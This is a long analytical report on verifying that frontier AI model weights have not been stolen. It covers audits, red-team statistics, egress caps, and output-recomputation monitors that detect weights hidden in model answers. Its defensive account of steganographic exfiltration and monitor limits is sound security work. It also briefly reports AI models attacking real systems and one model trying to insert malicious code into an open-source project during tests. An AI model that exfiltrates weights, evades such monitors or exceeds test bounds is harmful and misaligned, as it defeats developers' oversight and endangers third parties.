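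Investigators looking for signs that model weights were stolen could start by listing every place that holds a copy, including backups and old test versions. They would then try to match each logged read of those files to a known cause, such as a server starting up or a researcher running an approved experiment. They would follow up on any read they couldn't explain, and on any very large archive on a machine that should not hold one.

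An audit of controls tests a developer's defences, so it would probably reach the same conclusion about two developers with identical defences. This would be true even if a spy had copied one developer's weights through a flaw that nobody knew about and the other developer had never had an intruder. A compromise assessment might distinguish the two, because the spy may have left traces. The assessment therefore bears more directly on whether a theft has happened.

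An investigation that finds no sign of theft still has to report what it examined, because it could have missed one. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, investigators may find nothing from a theft a year ago. Some malware runs only in memory and disappears when the machine restarts. An employee who copied the weights during approved work may have left records that look legitimate. Investigators can search only the systems they can reach, which may exclude those of a cloud provider. A state's operators may also use tools that no investigator has seen before, or alter the logs.

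Security audits and later searches for signs of theft support each other. An auditor can check beforehand that the company records every access to the weights, keeps the records for years, and stores them where an intruder on the main network cannot change them. Without such records, a search that finds no theft is weak evidence that none occurred. If the records exist, investigators can state which systems they searched, what period the records covered, and what kinds of intrusion they would probably have found. No frontier developer appears to have published such a statement about its weights.

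### Weaknesses of audits and possible remedies

Auditors rarely examine every record. If employees bypass an approval rule in one of every 200 cases, an auditor who picks 25 cases at random has only about a 12% chance of seeing a violation (1 − 0.995^25), and would need about 600 cases for a 95% chance. Software can remove much of this problem by checking every record, which is practical for controls that already run on computers, but it does not help with events that nobody recorded.

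An audit can also be accurate but cover the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn of a company that secures its public service well but leaves its training systems or weight storage exposed. They also mention that an audit of the main product might miss customised weights that a developer has sent to a customer's own data centre. They recommend auditing the company as a whole, which is sensible but harder because it's tempting to audit whatever is easiest to measure. For instance, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range that its rules anticipated. An auditor could confirm this figure quickly without learning where the weights are.

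The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. An auditor who found signs of weight theft would have to give a client very bad news, possibly about a model the client had just released. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. These measures don't ensure that an auditor is competent, and few people understand both frontier AI and state espionage.

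Confidentiality is a harder problem, because auditors have the same reason as developers to keep weaknesses out of a public report. Auditors can partly address this by reading everything and stating publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR did for a safety document from Anthropic. Regulators and the company's board can also receive the full version. Auditors create some risk, since they are additional people with access to sensitive systems, but they can reduce it by working at the company's offices on devices the company controls. They also have little need to handle the weights, because most of the evidence is in logs and settings.

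Audit findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true. For security defences in general, they suggest a thorough review once or twice a year and extra reviews after major changes. This schedule seems reasonable for judging how well a company is defended, but weights can be stolen through a gap that lasts only a day. If a developer moves its weights into a new data centre the week after an audit, the auditor will not have examined the new site. A Type 2 report has the same limitation, since the period it covers ends before the accountants write it.

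### The audit commitments of 2026

Governments and developers made several promises about outside audits in 2026, but most do not clearly cover weight security. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, six companies committed to having an independent auditor or evaluator check their controls. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, these controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose to include weight theft, but none of the accord's four layers of oversight is about it.

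Developers have also started to admit evaluators to their offices. According to Appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, Anthropic is giving six METR employees company hardware and access to internal development systems, and it can request redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes about incidents or risks. These evaluators might hear about a theft that Anthropic already knew of, but their stated job does not include looking for one. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists tasks that concern the models' behaviour and how it is monitored, but none that concern weight security. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that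 only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits will start in 2028 at the earliest and will cover compliance with the law and the internal controls behind it. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. An auditor would therefore have to check whether a developer follows its plan,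 but the developer decides how ambitious the plan is. The same version requires developers to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

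## Penetration tests and red-team exercises

An auditor can confirm that a developer's defences work as its rules describe, but an attacker may find a way in that the rules don't cover. Companies pay skilled people to attack them and find such gaps. These staged attacks test two of the claims behind the no-theft premise: that the weights are too hard to steal, and that the developer would notice a theft.

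### Two kinds of test

In a penetration test, testers search an agreed set of systems for weaknesses and report what they find. A developer might ask them to spend two weeks on the website where customers log in. Its security staff usually know about the test. The resulting list of flaws to fix is useful, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could have used them to reach the weights, or whether anyone would have noticed.

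In a red-team exercise, the testers pursue a goal by any route the rules allow, and the defenders aren't told that the exercise is happening. For a frontier developer, the natural goal is to copy the weights, or a dummy file of the same size the company has planted beside them. A few managers know about the exercise so that they can step in if it endangers the business. The testers find a way into the network, move from machine to machine towards the goal, and record the time of each step. Afterwards they compare their notes with the defenders' records to see what the defenders noticed and when.

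The terms "penetration test" and "red-team exercise" overlap. Financial regulators use "threat-led penetration testing" to mean something much closer to a red-team exercise, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets criteria for which financial firms must undergo it. According to doratlpt.pages.dev, an unofficial guide to these rules, the testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks and imitate attackers that currently threaten the firm. A developer that reports regular "penetration testing" could mean an exercise like this or a two-week test of a website.

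A red-team exercise shows whether the testers reached their goal and whether the defenders noticed them. British regulators analyse prevention and detection separately in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024), a summary of such tests at banks and other financial firms.

| | Defenders noticed | Defenders did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers reached the weights** | Theft was possible. Detection worked, but it prevents a theft only if the alarm comes before the copy leaves. | Theft was possible, and a real thief might have gone unseen too. |
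| **Testers failed** | Both claims gain some support, for attackers no better than the testers. | The claim that theft is hard gains some support. The claim that the developer would notice gains none. |

A test is more conclusive when the testers reach the weights than when they fail. Success shows that they, or anyone more skilled, could have stolen the weights at the time of the test. Closing the route they used makes future theft harder, but it isn't evidence that the weights haven't already been stolen, so the developer also has to investigate who might have used the route earlier.

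### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023, a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began an unannounced attack on a large federal civilian agency (CISA, 2024). For about five months the testers imitated a foreign state's hackers, and for about three more they helped the agency's staff improve their defences.

The testers got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had failed to patch for three months, and through an employee who opened a malicious file. They took control of the agency's whole Windows network, including its most sensitive systems, and reached the network of a partner organisation. After meeting their first objectives, they began to imitate less skilled attackers to get the defenders' attention. After five months they still had not been detected, so they announced themselves. The dwell time, meaning the time between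 an intruder's entry and discovery, would therefore have been more than five months, by an unknown amount.

CISA describes several missed chances to detect the testers. Security software caught and isolated several of their tools, including the first malicious file, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on one group of servers without telling the security team. A fault in one of the testers' tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic through the network in an afternoon, and the monitoring did not flag it. That is a lot of data to go unnoticed, though at that rate a frontier model with two terabytes of weights would take 250 afternoons to move.

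The defenders were used to catching their in-house red team, whose methods they knew. A new team with different methods got past nearly all of their detection. A developer that always hires the same testers, and always catches them, could also be overestimating its ability to detect intruders.

The exercise also shows why a successful test should prompt a search for earlier intruders. CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the same server flaw, though it does not say whether this happened at the agency. The agency took more than two weeks to patch the flaw after the testers reported it, and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers.

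### Other published exercises

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month exercise requested by an American critical infrastructure organisation. The testers sent phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the malicious files, but a technical control blocked them. The testers then found a back door on a web server, probably left there by an earlier security test, and used it to get in. About two weeks later they controlled one of the servers that manage accounts across the Windows network. They reached some of the organisation's sensitive business systems but never found a way into the network that runs its physical equipment.

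The detection result is harder to interpret because the exercise did not measure how long an intruder would have lasted without a warning from the testers. The testers reported the back door because they thought it was so dangerous, and the defenders found much of the intrusion only after this warning. Over several weeks, the defenders reduced the testers' access to four machines. The managers who knew about the exercise eventually asked the defenders to stop blocking the testers and only watch, so that the exercise could continue. These decisions were sensible for the organisation's safety.

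According to CISA, its red teams commonly gain access to the system that manages an organisation's accounts, and they rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. If such testers usually succeed, their failure to breach a developer would be a good sign about its security. But CISA's results don't show how often testers would succeed against a frontier developer, which may well have better defences than the organisations CISA tested.

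Banks may be a closer comparison, because they have money, long experience of being targets, and regulators who insist on testing. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests on the live systems of British financial firms. The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The weaknesses they exploited included poorly tuned monitoring and a limited ability to detect data leaving the firm. The Bank of England does not report how many firms had each weakness or how long the testers went unnoticed, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from the results.

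### The statistics of failed attempts

Suppose a developer commissions five red-team exercises and the testers fail every time. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often ask how large *p* could be before such a run of failures would have a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

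*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five failures in a row are therefore compatible with defences that similar testers would beat almost half the time. That rate is an upper bound, not a best guess. Someone with other reasons to trust the defences, such as a thorough audit, can reasonably believe the true rate is much lower, but the tests alone don't show it.

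A developer can't solve this problem by testing more. If each exercise takes three months, 59 of them in a row would take almost 15 years, and the developer would have replaced most of its systems long before the last one.

The risk of theft grows with the number of real attacks. If each attack has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). To show by testing alone that the chance across 20 attacks is below 10%, a developer would need about 570 failed attempts in a row. Red-team exercises can expose weak defences quickly, but they can't show on their own that theft is very unlikely.

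The same formula applies to detection. If the defenders notice five staged thefts out of five, they might still miss up to 45% of similar ones. However, a large sample is much easier to collect here, because a developer can skip the break-in and stage only the last step, moving a dummy file out of the protected network, which it could feasibly repeat 59 times.

### How real attackers differ from testers

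The calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the tests, but real attackers often have more time. On RAND's scale, a leading state might spend a year on a standard operation and several years on a top priority. Such an attacker can wait for a temporary weakness. For example, the federal agency's web server was open to a known attack for three months, and testers who arrived after the patch would have had to find another way in.

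Well-funded attackers can also use software flaws that nobody else knows about. These flaws are expensive to find and lose much of their value once someone detects their use, so testers have little reason to use one on a client. In both of CISA's exercises, the testers got in through weaknesses that the organisation could have found and fixed. An intelligence service might use an unknown flaw if it wanted the weights badly enough.

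People are even harder to test. Testers can play a dishonest employee, as they did for the British banks, to show how far such an employee could get, but this does not measure how likely a real employee is to accept a large bribe or give in to threats against their family. Testers cannot lawfully make those threats, and few companies would want to find out which of their employees would accept a bribe.

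Testers also have to stay within the law and their contract. CISA notes that skilled attackers value routes from one organisation into another, but that assessments rarely cover these routes because of network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers' secrecy. This matters for developers that keep weights on other companies' computers. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to do their own penetration testing, but if each company tests only its own network, the connections between the networks may go untested.

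Some of the differences make the testers' task easier. Testers don't fear arrest, and at the infrastructure organisation managers told them which parts of the network held the sensitive systems. CISA's team at the federal agency also left the system logs intact, so a careful spy would probably have been harder to find than the team was.

Like the testers, a criminal gang has limited time and money and usually relies on known flaws and careless staff. If good testers fail to steal the weights in several exercises, that is evidence that most gangs would fail too. The exercises provide little evidence about whether a state that has made the weights a priority would succeed, because they leave out much of what makes such a state dangerous.

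### What developers have disclosed

In its May 2025 account of ASL-3, Anthropic said it had used red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find oversights in its controls. It also said it would keep engaging "world-class" penetration testers and red-teamers to look for weaknesses that could compromise the weights' security. It also runs a bug bounty programme that rewards people who report flaws.

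Anthropic published no results from these tests, either then or with its February 2026 list of controls. It did not say how many exercises there were, how long they lasted, whether the testers tried to reach the weights, whether they succeeded, or whether its staff noticed. Readers can conclude that the company takes testing seriously, which is mildly reassuring, but they cannot apply the statistics above without knowing the number of attempts and their outcomes.

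A useful disclosure could be short. For example, a developer could report that six testers, starting with an ordinary employee's laptop, spent four months trying to reach the weights and failed, and that the security team noticed them on day nine. This would give an attacker little help. CISA published a far more detailed account of the federal agency's failures and protected the agency by leaving out its name.

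One outside test at Anthropic has a public result, but it did not examine whether someone could steal the weights. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents for harmful behaviour. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. This suggests that someone new to Anthropic's controls can find problems in them fairly quickly.

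Other developers also recognise the value of such tests. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) counted penetration testing and red-teaming among the foundations of security for advanced AI. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He was describing good practice and gave no results from tests of members' weight security.

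### AI systems as attackers and testers

AI systems can now do some of the work of a skilled human attacker. Meserole told the subcommittee in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a set of hacking problems, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex practice network built by AISI. He also said the best systems could find previously unknown software flaws on their own.

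Claude models have also broken into real computer systems, in three incidents reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A mistake in the setup of an outside test environment had let the models onto the internet, and Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. The incidents don't show that the models could break into a frontier developer, whose defences may be much stronger than those of the systems the models entered.

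These abilities reduce the value of older tests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If human testers failed to reach a developer's weights in 2024, that was evidence about what a team of their size could do then. The same size team can probably do more now, so the 2024 result rules out fewer of today's attackers.

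A new test that uses a strong AI system should provide stronger evidence than one run by people alone, at least for attacks on software. The AI can make many more attempts, and it can search large amounts of code for unknown flaws, which narrows one of the gaps between testers and states. ai.rud.is reports that AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times in four days with several models. If 122 attempts to reach a developer's weights all failed, the formula would give an upper bound of about 2.4%.

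But that figure would be too optimistic as an estimate for attackers in general. Repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same things, so they are not independent samples of what attackers might try. The problem could be worse if a developer uses the same model for defence. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, and if Claude overlooks a flaw as a reviewer, it may also overlook it as an attacker.

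AI testers are also hard to keep within the agreed limits. In ten of AISI's 122 runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, a model picked the wrong target and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A developer would be reckless to run such a system near its most valuable files without firm restrictions, but each restriction makes the test less like a real attack.

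Frontier developers can test their defences with their newest model before anyone outside can use it. If that model fails to reach the weights, attackers with weaker models will probably find it difficult too. This advantage lasts only until a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking or attackers get an equally capable one, which may take only months. A developer that reports that testers failed to reach the weights should therefore give the date of the test and name the AI model they used.

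## Monitoring for weights leaving the servers

A red-team exercise lasts a few months at most, and its results start to go out of date when it ends. Monitoring can run for as long as the weights exist, and it is meant to detect real thefts instead of staged ones. A thief working over the network has to move the weights out of the developer's systems, and their size makes this hard to do quickly. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte, roughly a billion times the size of a page of text, which takes up a few kilobytes.

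A developer can use this difference by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, and by checking that the answers it sends to customers are what the model would have written.

### The arithmetic of a cap

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It sets a minimum time for any theft over that network:

*minimum time* = *size of the copy* ÷ *data allowed out per day*

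Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). The table shows how long a thief would need to move them under three caps, both at full size and compressed to a tenth of that size.

| Data allowed out per day | Full copy (2 TB) | Copy compressed tenfold (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2 days | About 5 hours |
| 50 GB | 40 days | 4 days |
| 5 GB | 400 days | 40 days |

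These are minimum times, because they assume that the thief uses the whole allowance and leaves nothing for customers or staff.

Compressing the weights affects how long they take to steal as much as the cap does. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reported compressing a small language model sixteenfold with a loss of 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test. Sixteenfold compression would reduce the 400 days in the table to 25. That factor may not carry over to a frontier model, but a developer that calculates from the full size of its weights will probably overestimate how much time it has.

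The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. If ten data centres each hold a copy of the weights and each may send out 5 GB a day, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each, reducing the time needed to steal a full copy from 400 days to 40.

A long minimum time is useful only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Suppose the developer's other monitoring has a 1% chance of exposing the thief on any given day. The chance of catching a two-day theft is then about 2%, rising to 33% for a 40-day theft and 98% for a 400-day one. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes each day's chance is independent of the others, whereas a monitor that can't detect an intruder's methods on the first day may not detect them a year later either.

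People also have to look for small flows of data. When CISA's red team attacked a federal agency, the agency's monitoring missed 8 GB leaving in one afternoon, more than the strictest cap in the table allows in a day.

Traffic records can sometimes support the claim that a model's weights have not been stolen. If a research network has sent out only 60 GB in total since the weights arrived, nobody can have sent a 200 GB copy through it. This argument requires complete records and a cautious estimate of the smallest copy worth stealing, but the developer doesn't have to recognise suspicious traffic. It doesn't work for a popular public service, which may send out as much data every few days as the model contains.

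### How far Anthropic has gone

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights. It presented many of its other new controls as established good practice, but described this one as more specific to protecting weights. The word "preliminary" suggests that the company expected to do more. In its longer report on the measures, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

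Anthropic's lists of controls still included a cap in February and August 2026, though one of the caveats the company redacted in August may concern it. Anthropic does not appear to have published the size of the cap, the systems it covers or the number of alarms it has triggered. Without the size, an outsider can't estimate how long it would take to steal a model.

Anthropic's central log monitoring and its two-person approval rule can also help it notice a theft before much data has left. Decoy files, which look like weights but have no use, can provide another signal. Since no approved job should open a decoy, an alarm from one is much less likely to be false than an alarm about unusual traffic. Decoys are common in computer security, but an intruder who already knows where the real files are may never open one.

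### The traffic that a developer can't cap

A developer can set a low traffic cap for a research network, but doing the same for a public service would turn customers away. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. An intruder who controls a server that answers customers could, in principle, smuggle out stolen data by hiding it in ordinary-looking answers, a technique known as steganography.

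Simple filters can catch crude attempts, such as an answer made up of long strings of numbers. A filter can also measure how predictable each answer is and flag text that no model would plausibly write. Neither gives much protection against a careful attacker, who can hide data in the choice among many natural-looking answers to the same question. Rinberg and colleagues therefore check whether the model would have given the particular answer being sent.

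A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one using random numbers. A formula generates those numbers from a single starting value, the seed. If two servers run the same model on the same question with the same seed, they should pick the same tokens.

In practice they sometimes differ. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

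Rinberg and colleagues found that this made only about 2% of tokens uncertain. Variation depends on the setup. When they sent one question to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5% of the points in the text had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own quiet machines.

### Recomputing answers on a trusted server

The check that Rinberg and colleagues propose works as follows:

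1. The system that passes answers to customers records each question and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server selects some of these records at random.
3. For each one, it runs the trusted copy of the model over the question and answer and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. If the recorded token is different, it estimates how likely normal numerical variation was to cause the difference.
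5. The security team investigates when the unlikely differences exceed a set threshold.

The trusted server processes the existing answers in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating them.

It also needs to check only a sample of the answers. If an intruder has altered 1% of answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer. One may not convince anybody, but a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

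The same check would reveal faulty software or a misconfigured server. This gives a developer a commercial reason to run it, but means many alarms will have causes other than theft. Investigators who get used to these alarms could overlook a real theft, as staff at the federal agency overlooked alerts about the red team.

### A security game

Rinberg and colleagues set up a security game to work out how much an intruder could leak. Cryptographers use such games to define exactly what an attacker can do and what counts as success, so they can prove limits that hold for every attacker who fits the definition. The parties in this game are an attacker inside the server, a partner outside, and a warden who checks the outgoing messages.

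1. The attacker and the partner agree on a method in advance.
2. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed.
3. The attacker produces a message that is supposed to be the model's answer.
4. The warden checks the message. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses.
5. If the message passes, the partner tries to reconstruct the string from it. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

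A warden's rule is good if it keeps two numbers small. The first, the false alarm rate α, is the largest fraction of honest answers that the rule flags. The second, ε, limits how much better the attacker can do than a blind guess at the string, which has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of success.

The number of tokens the warden would accept at each position limits how much information an attacker can leak there. If only one token is acceptable, the attacker has no choice and the token carries no hidden information. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and a choice among *k* can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. Without any check, a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens would allow 16 bits at every position.

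In a simplified case where 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token, about 0.13% of the 16 bits possible without a check. The limits measured in the experiments are looser, partly because the rule allows some odd tokens to avoid too many false alarms.

Rinberg and colleagues also prove tighter limits for cases where the partner doesn't know the seed. These limits require extra precautions, such as a long secret seed and a separate system that supplies the random numbers.

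### What the developer has to trust

The proofs hold only under certain conditions:

- The checking server runs the right code, and nobody can use it to smuggle out the weights.
- A tamper-evident log correctly records every question, answer and seed.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose or bias the random numbers.
- Each outgoing message answers an incoming one, and the attacker has no other way of signalling, such as through the timing of messages.

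These conditions are hard to meet if, as the method assumes, an intruder already controls the servers that answer customers. The method would be of little use if the intruder could also change the log or the checking server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server almost completely disconnected from other systems, or having independent teams run several checking servers. This is feasible because the server doesn't have to answer customers quickly and has little to send out.

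In the main text, Rinberg and colleagues allow outside attackers to choose the random number seeds, but in an appendix they rule this out and warn that the guarantees weaken sharply without trusted random numbers. A developer should follow the appendix's stricter condition.

The method is meant to help developers move from SL3 towards SL4 on RAND's scale, that is, from stopping criminals to stopping most standard operations by leading states. It could help by greatly slowing one route by which weights could leave the servers. But a leading state may also be able to compromise the log or the checking server, so the method gives less confidence against states than the mathematics alone would justify.

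### Three speeds of leakage

Rinberg and colleagues classify thefts by how long they take. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. For example, 10,000 servers could each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives security staff time to detect and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and the stolen model may have lost its value by then.

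The check doesn't stop a theft by itself, but it forces the thief either to leak the weights quickly and risk an alarm, or to leak them slowly enough that the answers still look normal. The mathematical limits apply to the slow leak.

A slow theft is still a problem for a misuse argument because, as Nevo pointed out, an outdated model can remain dangerous. A developer that relies on weights leaking slowly should therefore show that it would discover the intruder before the theft was complete, and not only that better models would have appeared by then.

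### The results on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models had about 3 billion to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The researchers took 500 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens.

For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. A theft would then take more than 200 times as long. In the example above, where a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, a thief could get out only about 5 GB a day, so stealing 2 TB would take at least 400 days instead of two. Compressing the weights tenfold would cut this to 40 days.

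The false alarm rate is per token, so the rate per answer is much higher. If false alarms occur independently across tokens, about 5% of honest 500-token answers will contain at least one (1 − 0.9999^500). A developer that checked 100,000 such answers a day would get false alarms on almost 5,000 of them. The rate also covers only tokens marked "dangerous", the most serious category. The rule can mark up to another 0.5% of tokens as "suspicious".

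The 0.5% is a ceiling on what any attacker could leak through the answers tested, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leakage to be much lower. Those answers came from ordinary conversations, and the researchers leave open how far the figure would hold for unusual questions. They also tested a standard way of generating text, while many commercial services use a faster one called speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Their monitoring method would need changes to work with some versions of speculative decoding.

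### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens but leave developers to decide how to combine the scores into an alarm. This is difficult because uncompromised servers also produce odd tokens, so an alarm triggered by a single odd token would constantly give false alarms. But an alarm that requires overwhelming evidence from a single answer would miss an intruder who leaks a little in each of many answers.

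Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a developer runs it afresh every day for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 97% (1 − 0.99^365). *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that accumulates evidence from one answer to the next and lets the developer check the result after each answer without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

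The test uses an e-process, a running score of the evidence against the claim that the server is honest. The score starts at 1. Each new answer multiplies it by a number above 1 if the answer looks suspicious and by a number below 1 if it doesn't. The multipliers must be chosen so that they average no more than 1 if the server is honest.

Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a certain kind of mismatch. The test could multiply the score by 2.8 for an answer with the mismatch and by 0.8 for an answer without it. The average multiplier for an honest server is then 1 (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8). The table compares a server that produces mismatches in 10% of answers with a compromised one that produces them in 30%.

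| Answers checked | Honest server: answers with a mismatch | Honest server: score | Compromised server: answers with a mismatch | Compromised server: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.14 | 6 | 21 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 9 | 98 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.02 | 12 | 449 |

No single answer in this example is convincing evidence of a compromise, because one in ten answers from an uncompromised server has the same kind of mismatch. But the excess mismatches accumulate, and with an alarm threshold of 200, the test detects the compromised server before the fortieth answer.

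The real test adjusts the multipliers as it runs, using only earlier answers, and leaves the score unchanged until mismatches have been more common than expected. An honest server's score therefore tends to stay near 1 instead of sinking as it does in the table, so if a compromise begins later, the score doesn't have to recover from a low value first.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the server is compromised. If the server is honest, every bet is fair or slightly unfavourable, so the gambler ends with at most $1 on average, however they decide when to stop.

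If the gambler had a 1% chance of ever reaching $200 and stopped as soon as they got there, they would end with at least $2 on average (1% of $200), because they can't lose more than they have. That is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching $200 can therefore be no higher than 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the game goes on. The French mathematician Jean Ville published this result in 1939, and statisticians call it Ville's inequality.

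Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 200, which gives a 0.5% chance of a false alarm no matter how long the monitor runs. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they have underestimated how often honest answers contain mismatches, so the total is 1% over the monitor's entire life.

### Calibrating on honest traffic

The guarantee depends on knowing how an honest server behaves. Mismatches alone are weak evidence that a server is dishonest, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers in the experiment contained at least one, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore also look at how close the choice between tokens was, since a mismatch is harder to attribute to rounding if one token was clearly ahead. They calculate a score for each of seven thresholds for "clearly" and average the seven scores.

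For each model, the researchers used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate how often honest answers cross them. They then assumed a rate somewhat higher than the one they observed, in case the sample had unusually few crossings. This makes false alarms less likely but the test less sensitive. Even if none of the 125 answers crosses a threshold, they must allow for a true rate of up to about 5.6%, the value of *q* for which (1 − *q*)^125 equals 0.005 ÷ 7. With 12,500 honest answers and no crossings, that limit would fall to about 0.06%. A developer with a busy service could easily collect that many answers, so it might detect weaker leaks than the researchers did.

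The guarantee depends on the calibration carrying over to later traffic. The model, hardware, software and mix of questions must stay the same, or at least not change in ways that make mismatches more common. A software update or a sudden influx of customers with unusual questions could break the guarantee, and the developer would then have to calibrate again. Frontier developers change their systems often, so in practice the unlimited guarantee may last only until the next update.

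The calibration answers must also come from a period when the developer knows the server was honest, because the test can only detect changes relative to that period.

### What the four-model experiment found

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-3B, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They simulated two attackers, one who couldn't see the seed and a stronger one who could. For each setting, they made 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing at random from a pool of 250 test answers.

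The test caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every stream for all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never raised an alarm on the honest streams. This is encouraging, but the streams reuse the same few hundred answers, so they are not 1,000 independent trials. The mathematical proof is better evidence than the experiment is that false alarms would stay rare over a long period.

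The test had mixed results against the attacker with the seed. The table shows the share of streams in which it raised an alarm at each of three leak rates, from about 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token.

| Model | Lowest leak rate | Middle leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

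The test did badly on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. On honest traffic, they produced three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the other two models, which made a leak harder to distinguish from normal variation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause. Still, a developer can't assume that a detection rate measured on one model applies to another.

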